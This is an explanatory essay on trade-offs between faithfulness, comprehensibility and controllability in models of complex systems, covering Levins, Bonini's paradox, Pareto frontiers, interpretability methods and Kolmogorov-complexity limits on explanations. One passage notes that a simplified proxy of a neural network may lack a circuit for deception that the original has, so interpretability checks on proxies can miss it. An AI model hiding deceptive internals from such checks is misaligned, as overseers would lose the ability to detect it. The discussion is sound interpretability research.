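# Trade-offs between faithfulness, comprehensibility and controllability in models of complex systems

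## The three properties and what a trade-off between them would be

A model is something people study or experiment on in place of another system, called its target system. Economists write equations for an economy, biologists simulate cells on computers, and researchers who want to know how a neural network works build a simpler network that imitates it. A model might match its target closely, be easy to understand, or help someone change the target in a way they want. People who model complex systems have long suspected that these merits conflict.

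The ecologist Levins (1966) wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that models serve the "overlapping but not identical goals of understanding, predicting, and modifying nature", and that no manageable model maximises every virtue that would help with them. These goals correspond loosely to three properties of a model. Understanding calls for comprehensibility, prediction for faithfulness to the target, and modifying nature for controllability. However, the virtues that Levins held to be incompatible were generality, realism and precision, which philosophers have argued over ever since. He listed "the need to understand and also to control" only on the last page, among the conflicts that force scientists to keep several models of the same thing, and did not argue for it separately.

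### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a model's outputs or inner workings match the target system on a stated range of inputs. Outputs are the easier half to measure. Give the model $M$ and the target $T$ the same inputs and average the gap between their results:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[d(M(x), T(x))\big]$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\mu$ describes how often each input $x$ comes up. Inner workings need a different test, in which someone changes a part of the model and the corresponding part of the target, then checks that the two still agree. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention.

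A model can reproduce a system's output without establishing anything about its mechanism. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos. The detailed model has five variables and 13 free parameters, and it represents the molecules that together act as a switch when a cell starts to divide. The small model replaces those molecules with the switch's measured response curve, so it has only two variables and three free parameters. Both produce similar oscillations. A good fit also doesn't show that the detailed model has the right molecular rates. When the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of its internal parameters, a broad range of production and breakdown rates for the key protein, Cyclin B, still gave a cycle of about 40 minutes, because a change in one rate can compensate for a change in another.

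Neural networks raise the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer what networks compute, notes that two networks can produce the same output using different internal algorithms. A simplified proxy may therefore contain different circuits from the original. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the proxy, the original may still have one.

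Conversely, a sign inside a system can help predict its behavior but mislead about the cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on simple artificial tasks that allowed more than one rule for unfamiliar inputs. Attention patterns (records of which parts of an input the network draws on) let them predict which rule each network would follow. But when they disabled the parts of a network that produced these patterns, they found that some of the patterns suppressed the rule they predicted.

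The other half of the definition, the range of inputs, is easy to overlook. Suppose a target outputs its first input, $x_1$, and the second input, $x_2$, equals the first in every recorded case. A model that outputs $x_2$ has zero error on these cases. But if someone sets $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the model outputs 0 when the target outputs 1. More data in which the two inputs are equal would not reveal this failure. This matters to anyone who plans to intervene in a system, because interventions tend to create combinations of inputs that never appeared in observational data.

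*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of networks were less faithful to the originals on new kinds of input, such as programming languages absent from training, than on familiar material. The simplified versions kept only the strongest directions in each network's internal representations. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI scientifically, recommends a stricter test for any proposed mechanism, in which researchers change the inputs so that the mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts fail, then check whether the explanation still predicts what the network does.

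### Comprehensibility

Comprehensibility is how well a person can follow a model. The practical test is whether they can predict its output for a given input, or say what a change to the model would do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.

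No family of models inherently has these qualities. Even decision trees, which are known for their clarity, can be hard to understand. A full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 endpoints, so a person can trace any single prediction in ten steps without understanding the whole tree. Lipton argues that a very deep tree, or a linear model with many inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model may also need heavily processed inputs to predict as well as a network does, and its weights then apply to quantities that mean little to people.

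Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it. They concede that the formulas in use are various measures of size. Size is easy to count, but it is only a substitute for testing how much effort people need.

Asking people whether they understand is an even worse test. In *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, the organisation theorist Starbuck (2004) recalls analysing an experiment with business teams. After a couple of weeks, he had a complete and logical account of why each variable correlated with some variables and not others. Then he found that his assistant had left out two minus signs while correcting the data. The theory had felt satisfying despite the errors, but asking him to predict new results might have shown that it was wrong.

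### Controllability

The word "control" covers three different things, and a claim about one of them often slides into a claim about another.

Controllability can mean the ability to use a model to control its target. For example, an engineer might use a simulation to choose actions that will bring an aircraft to a chosen state, and a central bank might do the same for an economy. The natural measure is how far the target ends up from the goal when someone takes the actions chosen with the model.

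Another is control over the model itself, the ability to find and correct its errors. An experimenter can measure this by planting faults in a model and counting how many faults people find, how many they repair, and how many new ones they introduce. Extra detail may make a model harder to correct. *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (remember and Alfour, 2022) observes that computer code that handles more cases is harder to change without breaking something elsewhere, though it illustrates the point and does not measure it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can "predict, audit, or modify" a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Under that definition, a model that people can predict but cannot fix counts as half interpretable. Because the definition combines these abilities into one property, it can't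 be used to ask whether one brings the other.

Control engineers have a stricter meaning. They call a system controllable if some choice of inputs can drive it from any starting state to any final state in finite time. For a linear system, with state $\mathbf{x}$ made up of $N$ numbers and inputs $\mathbf{u}$, the equation of motion is

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{u}$$

where $A$ holds the influences of the parts on each other and $B$ shows where the inputs enter. As Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain, the engineer Rudolf Kalman found an exact test. The system is controllable if and only if the matrix

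$$\mathcal{C} = [B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{N-1}B]$$

has rank $N$, meaning that its columns point in enough independent directions to span every possible state.

Take a stick balanced upright on a palm. Near the vertical, its state is the position and velocity of its top, and the input is the position of the hand. With $g$ for gravity and $L$ for the stick's length,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ g/L & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ -g/L \end{bmatrix}, \quad \mathcal{C} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -g/L \\ -g/L & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

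The two columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the stick is controllable. A hub that drives two other nodes, with one input applied to the hub, also has rank 2, but controlling all three nodes requires rank 3. Starting from rest, the two outer nodes always move in a fixed proportion, so no signal to the hub can set them separately. Adding a second input to either outer node makes the system controllable.

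The hub network is about as easy to understand as a system can be, and its equations can be exactly right, yet a person with only the one input cannot control it. Controllability in the engineer's sense is a property of the target and the available inputs, so a better model cannot provide it. Control through a model requires this property, so failure to control a system is weak evidence against the model until someone has checked that control was possible.

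### Models of the world and models of other models

A model's target can be something in the world, such as an epidemic described by an equation. It can also be a neural network that an explanation describes, and the network may itself be a model of something else. Evidence about trade-offs comes from records of economic and weather models, which concern a model's fit to the world, and from experiments on explaining neural networks, which concern one model's fit to another.

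Lipton recounts a medical case that shows how far the two can diverge. A model of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data showed the same pattern, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. The explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" would be faithful to the model, but using it to decide whom to treat first could kill people, since asthma patients would lose the care that had protected them.

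The distinction can change the numbers in an explanation even when nobody has made a mistake. Many methods divide a prediction among the inputs with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. The rule adds the members one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages over all the orders. Suppose the earlier system, which outputs $x_1$, is used on data where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and each averages 0, and an analyst wants to explain the output when both are 1. If the analyst sets $x_2$ to 1 and lets $x_1$ vary independently, the expected output stays at 0, so $x_1$ gets all the credit and $x_2$ none. If the analyst instead uses only the cases in the data where $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever input is added first then gets all the credit, and each averages one half.

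Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between the two depends on the use. A different choice worked better in each of their two real examples, credit risk and biological discovery. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the drawback of being true to the model is having to query it on combinations of inputs that never arise in practice.

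Lipton points out that explaining an opaque model after the fact lets people interpret it without giving up any predictive performance. But the explanation is a second model, which may not be faithful to the first. Subhash and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, the only possible gap is between the model and the world. Otherwise there is also a gap between the model and its explanation. They report that capturing a model's true decision process often conflicts with keeping the explanation easy to understand. There are also proofs about how much a short explanation must leave out.

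### Bonini's paradox

The best-known claim that making a model more faithful makes it harder to understand is named after Charles Bonini. For his doctorate at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Bonini wrote a program that simulated a hypothetical firm's decisions about output, prices and so on. He could generate many years of decisions in a short time, and vary both the firm's procedures and its environment, but he could not explain the results. "We cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model," he wrote in 1963, in a passage that his fellow student Starbuck quotes.

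Starbuck named the paradox after Charles Bonini. In *Computer Simulation of Human Behavior* (1971), John Dutton and Starbuck wrote, "As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes less understandable." They also put it another way, saying that a model that grows more realistic becomes "just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents". The poet Paul Valéry had made a similar point in 1942, remarking that what is simple is always false and what is not simple is unusable.

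The first wording describes a decline at every step, while the second describes where the process ends and allows for details that cause no decline along the way. Levins had a similar end point in mind when he imagined a one-to-one model of an ecosystem with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations. He gave three objections: there would be too many parameters to measure, the equations would be too much for computers to handle, and the solution "would have no meaning for us". Better instruments and faster computers weaken the first two objections but not the third, which concerns what people can understand.

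The first wording is too strong as a general law. Gelens and colleagues describe simulations of a cell's internal skeleton with hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, all obeying a few physical rules. The simulations have few parameters, so researchers can explore them systematically and find out, for instance, whether a star-shaped structure needs active motors to form. The work of exploring such a model grows with the number of unmeasured parameters but barely with the number of filaments.

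Bonini's paradox also does not cover controllability. Bonini could not trace the causes inside his simulated firm, but he could change its rules and rerun its history, which no one can do with a real company.

### The Pareto frontier

With three properties there is usually no single best model, but we can discard any model that another dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The remaining models make up the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse. Here are five invented models, with scores out of ten.

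| Model | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Controllability | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 | No: B is better on all three |
| E | 8 | 2 | 5 | No: A ties on comprehensibility and wins on the rest |

D and E are the wrong choices for anyone with these needs. The choice between A, B and C can't be made from the scores alone and depends on what the model is for. B scores three points lower than A on faithfulness but higher on comprehensibility and controllability, so two properties can improve together even along a three-dimensional frontier.

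Whether one model dominates another also depends on the criteria used to compare them. The three-parameter frog-embryo model dominates the 13-parameter one when the two are scored on simplicity and the timing of the cycle. Adding faithfulness to the molecular mechanism as a criterion puts the 13-parameter model back on the frontier.

On any frontier with only two properties, one property falls as the other rises, because a model that scored lower on both than another model would not be on the frontier. This would happen even if the scores were random. The fall in faithfulness from 9 to 6 to 3 as comprehensibility rises from 2 to 6 to 9 is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

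If someone built a sixth model that scored 9, 7 and 8, it would dominate A, B, D and E, and only it and C would remain undominated. The original table could not rule this out because it covered only models that people had already built. Showing that no better model is possible requires an argument about every model of some stated kind. Gelens and colleagues make this distinction for whole-cell simulations, which track the individual molecules of a cell through its life and have more parameters than anyone can explore. They judge that these simulations have so far given little understanding of mechanism, but call that claim "contingent, not principled", because hardly anyone has yet done the analysis that might extract such understanding.

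## Philosophical arguments about trade-offs between model virtues

Levins's claim that generality, realism and precision conflict came out of a practical problem. In the 1960s, biologists were combining population genetics and ecology, which relied on incompatible simplifications. Population geneticists usually held the environment constant and followed one species at a time, while ecologists let the environment vary and ignored evolution. A one-to-one model would have needed everything from both fields. Levins ruled it out because it would have been too complex to solve or understand, and many of its parameters would each have taken a lifetime to measure.

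Levins saw biologists handling the trade-off between generality, realism and precision in three ways. Fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that affect one population over a short period, measured them fairly accurately and solved the equations by computer, which gave numerical predictions for that population alone. Physicists who moved into ecology gave up realism. They used the Volterra equations for predators and prey, which leave out time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models, often just graphs, specified whether a curve rises or falls but not its equation. The models could predict, for example, which of two faunas would have the broader diets, but not how much broader.

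Realism and precision are both parts of faithfulness. Realism is whether the parts of a model match the parts of the target. Precision is how definite the model's claims are, and it adds to faithfulness only if those claims are right. Generality is the range of systems that the model covers. None of the three is comprehensibility or controllability, so Levins's three-way conflict between them doesn't directly show that faithful models are hard to understand or use. But Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, points out that Levins started with four virtues and dropped one, manageability. The omission matters because the other three compete only when models have to be manageable. If nobody had to measure, solve or understand the model, a biologist could keep adding detail for every species at once.

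### Agreement among false models

When a model gives up one virtue, its results may come from its simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called a result on which the models agree a robust theorem.

His main example is that an uncertain environment favours a population that can live in a broad range of conditions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two habitats, and habitat 1 makes up 60% of the environment. There are also two specialist types, each with a fitness of 1 in its own habitat and 0.1 in the other. If each individual meets both habitats in small patches, fitness is an ordinary average. Type 1 then has a fitness of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$, which is higher than the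 0.55 of an even mixture of the two types. If the whole environment switches from one generation to the next, fitness multiplies over time. Type 1 then averages $1^{0.6} \times 0.1^{0.4} \approx 0.40$ per generation, which is lower than the mixture's 0.55.

Levins's second model has a continuous range of environments $s$, which occur with frequency $P(s)$, and gives the population a fixed total fitness $C$ to spread over them. When the environment varies over time, the best choice of fitness $W(s)$ solves

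$$\max_W \int P(s)\log W(s)\,ds \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int W(s)\,ds = C$$

The solution is $W(s) = C\,P(s)$. A population should spread its fitness more widely in a more varied environment. A third model, which follows the inheritance of a gene with two variants, gives a similar result.

Agreement can also mislead. Consider the proposition that species with a high growth rate $r$ have smaller populations on average. It follows from the logistic equation, in which $K$ is the number of individuals that the environment can support:

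$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K - x)}{K}$$

The result also follows from a Volterra system with many species. But the two models are not independent, because both rely on the same side effect of a high $r$, a faster crash when a population overshoots. If we subtract a term $px$ for outside predators, the logistic population settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models known to be false does not make their conclusion true. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that each model combines a core $C$, which may be true, with a convenient extra assumption $V_i$. If $C$ and $V_i$ together imply a result $R$ for every $i$, and the $V_i$ cover all the possibilities, then $C$ alone implies $R$. The logic is sound, but biologists cannot list all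 the possibilities, and they still have to test $C$ against nature. Robustness, meaning agreement among models small enough to understand, therefore provides some of the confidence that a more faithful model would have given. This applies mainly to qualitative conclusions, since models with different equations will rarely agree on a number.

### Sufficient parameters

Levins also explained how a small model can stand in for a large one. Geneticists combine the many physiological effects of an organism's genes into "fitness" instead of tracking each one. He called such a summary a sufficient parameter, one of a few quantities that together contain most of the important information about what happens at a given level. In the theorem about broad niches, "uncertainty" is another sufficient parameter, which combines the effects of changes over time, patchy habitats and scarce food.

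A changeable, patchy or unproductive environment is uncertain, but knowing only that an environment is uncertain does not tell us which of these it is. This hardly matters to someone who wants to understand why niches are broad, but a conservationist who wants to make the environment less uncertain needs to know which of the causes to act on. Levins's remedy was to add subordinate models that link uncertainty back to its causes.

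There may also be several equally good summaries. Levins measured the niche breadth $B$ of Puerto Rican fruit flies in two ways, from the proportions $p_i$ of each species that turned up in 21 collections:

$$\log B = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{B} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

*Drosophila melanogaster* scored slightly higher than an unnamed species, X6, on the first measure (14.4 to 13.9) but lower on the second (10.5 to 12.0). Levins held that neither measure was the true one and recommended reporting both.

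### Whether the virtues have to conflict

Orzack and Sober's larger complaint was that Levins's virtues need not conflict at all. They defined a model as more general than another if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect, and precise if it gives point predictions. Now compare two equations for the growth of a population of size $N$:

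$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2$$

The equation with $\alpha$ includes the effect of crowding, so it is more realistic. It is also more general, because setting $\alpha = 0$ gives back the simpler equation. With measured values for $r$ and $\alpha$, it also makes point predictions, so the modeller has apparently given up nothing.

Levins replied that zero may be just another number to a mathematician but not to a biologist, who has to look for every factor in the model. A model made more general by adding factors that can be set to zero will include predators and time lags even for systems where they have no effect. He also denied that more variables always mean more realism. It is realistic to say that plants need nutrients. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium gives a model more variables, but wrongly implies that nitrogen and phosphorus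 don't matter.

He added that he had been describing the process of model building, not sorting finished models into types. He listed understandability among the criteria he had mentioned "but not pursued". He had claimed that the three virtues could not all be maximized at once, but he had not denied that they can rise together. Anyone can make a model worse on all three, and undoing the damage then improves all three.

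To illustrate this, Levins drew the available models as a region on a graph with one virtue on each axis. A poor model near the origin can easily improve on both. Near the edge of the region there is less room for joint improvement, and on the edge itself one virtue can rise only if the other falls. But if the region were a rectangle, the model at its top right corner would be best on both virtues and there would be no trade-off. Levins put the burden of proof on anyone who believed the region was a rectangle. His only reason was the general one that a maximum under constraints is usually lower than one without them.

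The drawing needs an axis that ranks models by realism, but he also claims that realism depends so much on the question that nobody can rank models by realism as such. Fixing the question and the range of inputs beforehand would solve this, though the region could then have a different shape for each question.

Odenbaugh defended Levins in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology* (2002), arguing that Levins's thesis concerned the practice of building models, whereas Orzack and Sober had examined models' formal properties. Orzack disagreed in *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"* (2005), maintaining that the claimed trade-off is logically incoherent and gives modellers no useful guidance.

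Odenbaugh's reading fits the 1966 paper better, since all of the paper's reasons against the one-to-one model concern what people can measure, solve or understand. But it also weakens the thesis, because practical limits change. The caption to Levins's own drawing describes the region as the set of possible models "at a particular time". Such a trade-off can constrain everyone working today without ruling out a better model later.

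### Four relations between two virtues

Much of the dispute came from using "trade-off" for several different relations. In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) distinguished three kinds of trade-off and a weaker relation called simple attenuation.

| Relation | What it means for two properties |
|---|---|
| Simple attenuation | Raising one makes it more difficult to raise the other |
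| Levins trade-off | No model has both at their maximum |
| Increase trade-off | No change to a model raises both |
| Strict trade-off | Any rise in one forces a fall in the other |

A strict trade-off entails an increase trade-off, because a strict trade-off rules out any change that raises both properties. It also entails a Levins trade-off, unless all the models have the same scores. An increase trade-off entails a Levins trade-off if some model is below the maximum on both properties, because replacing that model with one that was best on both would raise both. None of these entailments holds in reverse, and simple attenuation entails none of the other three.

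The argument about spoiling and repairing a model also applies to faithfulness, comprehensibility and controllability. Deleting a spurious term from an equation can make a model more faithful, easier to follow and more useful for control at the same time. So no strict or increase trade-off holds between any two of these properties across all models. A trade-off could still hold within a narrower set, such as models that experts have already refined.

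Dutton and Starbuck's first wording of Bonini's paradox describes a strict trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility, because understanding drops as the model becomes more complete. Their other wording, in which a realistic enough model becomes as hard to understand as the world, requires only a Levins trade-off. Sufficient parameters suggest that the trade-off between comprehensibility and controllability is simple attenuation, because a summary makes it harder to see what to change, but subordinate models can recover the causes.

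Levins gave a reason to expect attenuation between faithfulness and controllability. Each added variable brings another parameter to measure, and complex models are often more sensitive to errors in their parameters. A model with more of the right mechanisms can therefore be worse at predicting what an action will do. He thought that the very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simpler ones, but he cited no comparisons.

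To claim that there is a frontier between two properties, one needs to show only a Levins trade-off, meaning that no model is best on both. The frontier then has at least two models with different scores, whereas a model that was best on both would dominate all the others and reduce the frontier to a point. But a model inside the frontier can be replaced by one that is better on one property and no worse on the other. Someone who warns that making a particular model clearer will make it less accurate therefore has to show that the model is already on the frontier, or at least that nobody can find a better one.

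These definitions apply to pairs of properties, so they can miss a conflict among three. Suppose that the only three models available score (10, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). For each pair of properties, one model has the maximum score on both, so there is no Levins trade-off between any two, but no model has the maximum score on all three. This would be exactly the situation Levins described if each of his strategies fully achieved the two virtues it kept, yet it would not count as a Levins trade-off. Studies of each pair among faithfulness, comprehensibility and controllability could therefore all find no trade-off and still leave open whether a single model can maximize all three.

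### Splitting prediction from understanding

The complexity scientist David Krakauer thinks complex systems now split science into a fine-grained science for prediction and a coarse-grained science for understanding. This amounts to a Levins trade-off, since the first produces more faithful models and the second more comprehensible ones. Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued for a similar division in neuroscience.

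Levins also expected scientists to need several models, but he wanted them connected. In his scheme, a detailed model explains the summary terms that a coarser model takes for granted, and understanding comes from relating the two. That understanding would be lost if nobody could connect the predictive model to the coarse theory. Sufficient parameters also count against treating this split as universal, since in some systems a coarse description that keeps most of the important information may predict well.

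In *Shaking up the dogma*, Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz say they think people can often avoid the conflict between accuracy and interpretability. They define a trade-off by two conditions: nobody can satisfy both goals together, and the choice between them is hard. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability trade off, and think the vagueness of "interpretability" makes it harder to prove. They assume the conflict for the sake of argument and look for applications in which one of these conditions fails.

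A model can sometimes be made more comprehensible without losing accuracy. Courts in the United States use a complex proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a model with three rules that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes, and found it equally accurate. This is a counterexample to a strict trade-off, because comprehensibility rose and accuracy did not fall, but not to an increase trade-off, because accuracy did not rise too. It also shows that COMPAS was inside the frontier. Grote and Buchholz argue that the trade-off can be avoided this way only for structured data with meaningful features, and concede that machine learning is most useful for data without such features, such as images.

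For images, the paper cites neural networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples learned in training. One such network classifies masses in mammograms with nearly state-of-the-art accuracy and highlights the areas it relies on in a way that matches how doctors reason. The paper acknowledges that calling such a network "interpretable" shifts the meaning of the word. The network is interpretable in that it works with familiar medical concepts, but a person still can't work through its calculations.

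Their other way to avoid the trade-off is to find a use for which one goal clearly matters more. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, which researchers can then check by experiment. Grote and Buchholz argue that prediction takes priority here because researchers are not close to understanding how proteins fold, so it is easy to choose the most accurate model. But this doesn't make AlphaFold any easier to understand, so the Levins trade-off remains even when everyone agrees on which goal to prioritize. They also suggest that researchers might later compress AlphaFold into a simpler model of similar accuracy. That would avoid the trade-off, but they note that nobody has tried it.

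So their argument works best as a warning against assuming a trade-off before looking for a better model. It is weaker against Krakauer, whose division concerns complex systems, and AlphaFold is an example of that division. Grote and Buchholz also value interpretability mainly because it gives people control over a model, for instance by helping them detect biases. If that is right, a loss of interpretability matters only as far as it makes errors harder to find and correct, which experimenters can measure.

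### Attenuation without a fixed limit

Rice describes a conflict between two practical aims. Scientists want models with parameters they can check against experiments and models they can apply to many systems. Meeting one aim tends to make the other harder, partly because of scale. The ecologist Stuart Pimm wrote in 1991 that a ten-year study counts as long-term in ecology and that studies rarely cover more than a few hectares, whereas the patterns ecologists want to explain unfold over decades or centuries and across large regions.

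One of Rice's examples is a study of how many eggs a beetle should lay on a single seed, where larvae compete for food. The biologist Kenneth Wilson ran eight experiments to take measurements, including how competition affects the weight of emerging adults and how long it takes to lay eggs. He could then compare several models with the beetles' behaviour in detail, but the measurements came from one population of one species.

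The statistician R. A. Fisher, by contrast, defined fitness as the rate at which carriers of a trait increase or decrease in number, which let him prove a theorem about natural selection that biologists can apply to any evolving population. But he admitted that nobody would ever have the figures needed to calculate the genetic changes under way in a real population. A population often has more possible genotypes than organisms, and each genotype needs its own rate.

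In other cases, scientists achieve both aims. Physicists often model a material at a scale between its atoms and the whole object, using quantities that describe how groups of particles vary together. These quantities persist long enough for researchers to observe them by scattering X-rays or neutrons, whereas many quantities at smaller scales change too quickly to measure. They also depend little on the finer details, so the same model works for materials with very different atoms. Here the coarse description is easier to test and applies more widely, which suggests that coarse models do not always sacrifice accuracy for understanding.

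Rice concludes that the relation is simple attenuation, since a strict trade-off would have ruled out the physicists' success. One case is enough to establish this, but three hand-picked cases can't show how common such successes are. Rice notes that they depend on a fortunate combination of stable quantities that are largely independent of finer detail, instruments that can measure those quantities, and a modelling method that uses them.

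## Proofs that short explanations must leave something out

Grote and Buchholz knew of no proof that accuracy and interpretability trade off. Proofs do exist for a narrower trade-off, between how short an explanation is and how closely it matches the model it explains. These proofs rely on a definition of complexity from computer science.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop can print it, so its complexity is tiny compared with its length. The digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is also low. A string of coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, so the shortest one is roughly "print" followed by the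 string itself.

The choice of programming language matters little for long strings. A program written in one language can run in another with the help of a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes every string's complexity by at most a constant. For a short string, though, that constant may be larger than the complexity. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, which is a more serious limitation. People can look for shorter programs, but they usually can't tell whether they have found the shortest.

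### Explanations with a limit on their length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function $g$ that imitates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity $K(g)$ is at most $k$ bits, where $k$ stands for how much a person can take in. The smallest error that any such explanation can reach is

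$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g)$$

The error $\mathcal{E}$ can be the average gap between the two functions' outputs or the largest gap on any input. The lowest error achievable within $k$ bits, plotted against $k$, is the Pareto frontier between shortness and faithfulness. This curve never rises, because every explanation that fits within 100 bits also fits within 200.

Rao's central result is that an explanation with no error on any input must be at least as complex as the model itself. This follows almost entirely from the definitions. If an explanation $g$ gives the same output as the model $f$ on every input, they are the same function, so any program for $g$ is also a program for $f$. The length of the shortest program for $f$, written $K(f)$, therefore can't exceed $K(g)$, so any explanation with $K(g) < K(f)$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input.

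This is a Levins trade-off between shortness and exact faithfulness, and it holds for every model too complex to fit within the limit. But the proof doesn't show how often the explanation and the model disagree. They could differ on only one input in a trillion. And because nobody can calculate $K(f)$ in general, the theorem rarely helps show whether a particular explanation could be shorter.

### Counting the functions that have short descriptions

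Counting shows how few functions have a short exact description. A function that takes 10 bits and returns yes or no has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and each computes at most one function. So fewer than one function in $2^{923}$ has an exact description of 100 bits or less, whatever the programming language. By the same reasoning, fewer than one in a thousand has a program shorter than 1,014 bits, so nearly all of these functions have no exact description much shorter than a list of all 1,024 answers.

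Now suppose the explanation may be wrong on 10% of the inputs, or 102 of them. Each program then covers every function that differs from its own in at most 102 places. The number of these is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{102} \binom{1024}{i} \le 2^{1024\,H(0.1)} \approx 2^{480}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Together, programs of up to 100 bits cover fewer than $2^{101+480} = 2^{581}$ functions, or one in $2^{443}$. Covering every function would require a limit of more than 540 bits. So even with errors allowed on a tenth of the inputs, an explanation of a typical function needs slightly more than half as many bits as the full list.

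Rao makes the stronger claim that, for almost all random functions, every explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs until it is nearly as long as the full list. Rao's proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list. The full claim can't be right, because a program that lists the first 900 answers and answers "no" to everything else would be wrong on about 62 inputs, or 6%.

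These counts treat all $2^{1024}$ functions as equally likely, and almost all of them have no pattern. Scientists mostly study the ones that do. For example, "Answer yes if most of the bits are 1" exactly describes one of these functions in a single line. A trained neural network is not a random draw either, since it can handle new inputs only if its task has some regularity. The counting argument shows that most conceivable functions have no good short explanation, but it doesn't show that this is true of an economy or a neural network.

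Short explanations lose more accuracy for some functions than for others, even when the functions are equally complex. A "switch system," for example, answers "no" whenever its first input bit is 0 and otherwise looks up the answer in an arbitrary table of 512 entries. A second system sorts its inputs into 512 pairs and gives both members of each pair the same arbitrary answer. Each takes about 512 bits to describe exactly, but the explanation "the answer is always no" is wrong about 25% of the time for the switch system and about 50% of the time for the second.

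Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, studied curves like Rao's for individual strings of data and proved that they can take roughly every shape, so there is no general rate at which faithfulness falls as an explanation gets shorter. Rao's claim that each extra bit eventually brings a smaller improvement is trivially true, because the error is zero once the length limit reaches $K(f)$ and stays there. The loss of faithfulness therefore has to be measured for each system. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, did this for real data from several domains, using ordinary compression software in place of ideal compression, which can't be computed.

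### Smooth functions and local explanations

Many models change their output only gradually as their inputs change. A function of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. To explain such a function to within an error of $\delta$, Rao divides the space of inputs into small cubes and lists the output at the centre of each. This needs at least $L\sqrt{d}/2\delta$ cubes along each side. With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a function of one input needs 5 cubes, a function of two needs 64, and a function of ten needs about 1.1 trillion.

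Such a list is enough, but it may not be necessary. The function $f(x) = x_1$ is just as smooth, and a one-line program computes it exactly in any number of dimensions. Rao also gives a lower bound on the error of order $L \cdot 2^{-k/d}$, but this can't hold for every smooth function, since $f$ is a counterexample. Even where the bound holds, it implies only that the length must grow in proportion to $d$, whereas Rao concludes that exponential growth is unavoidable.

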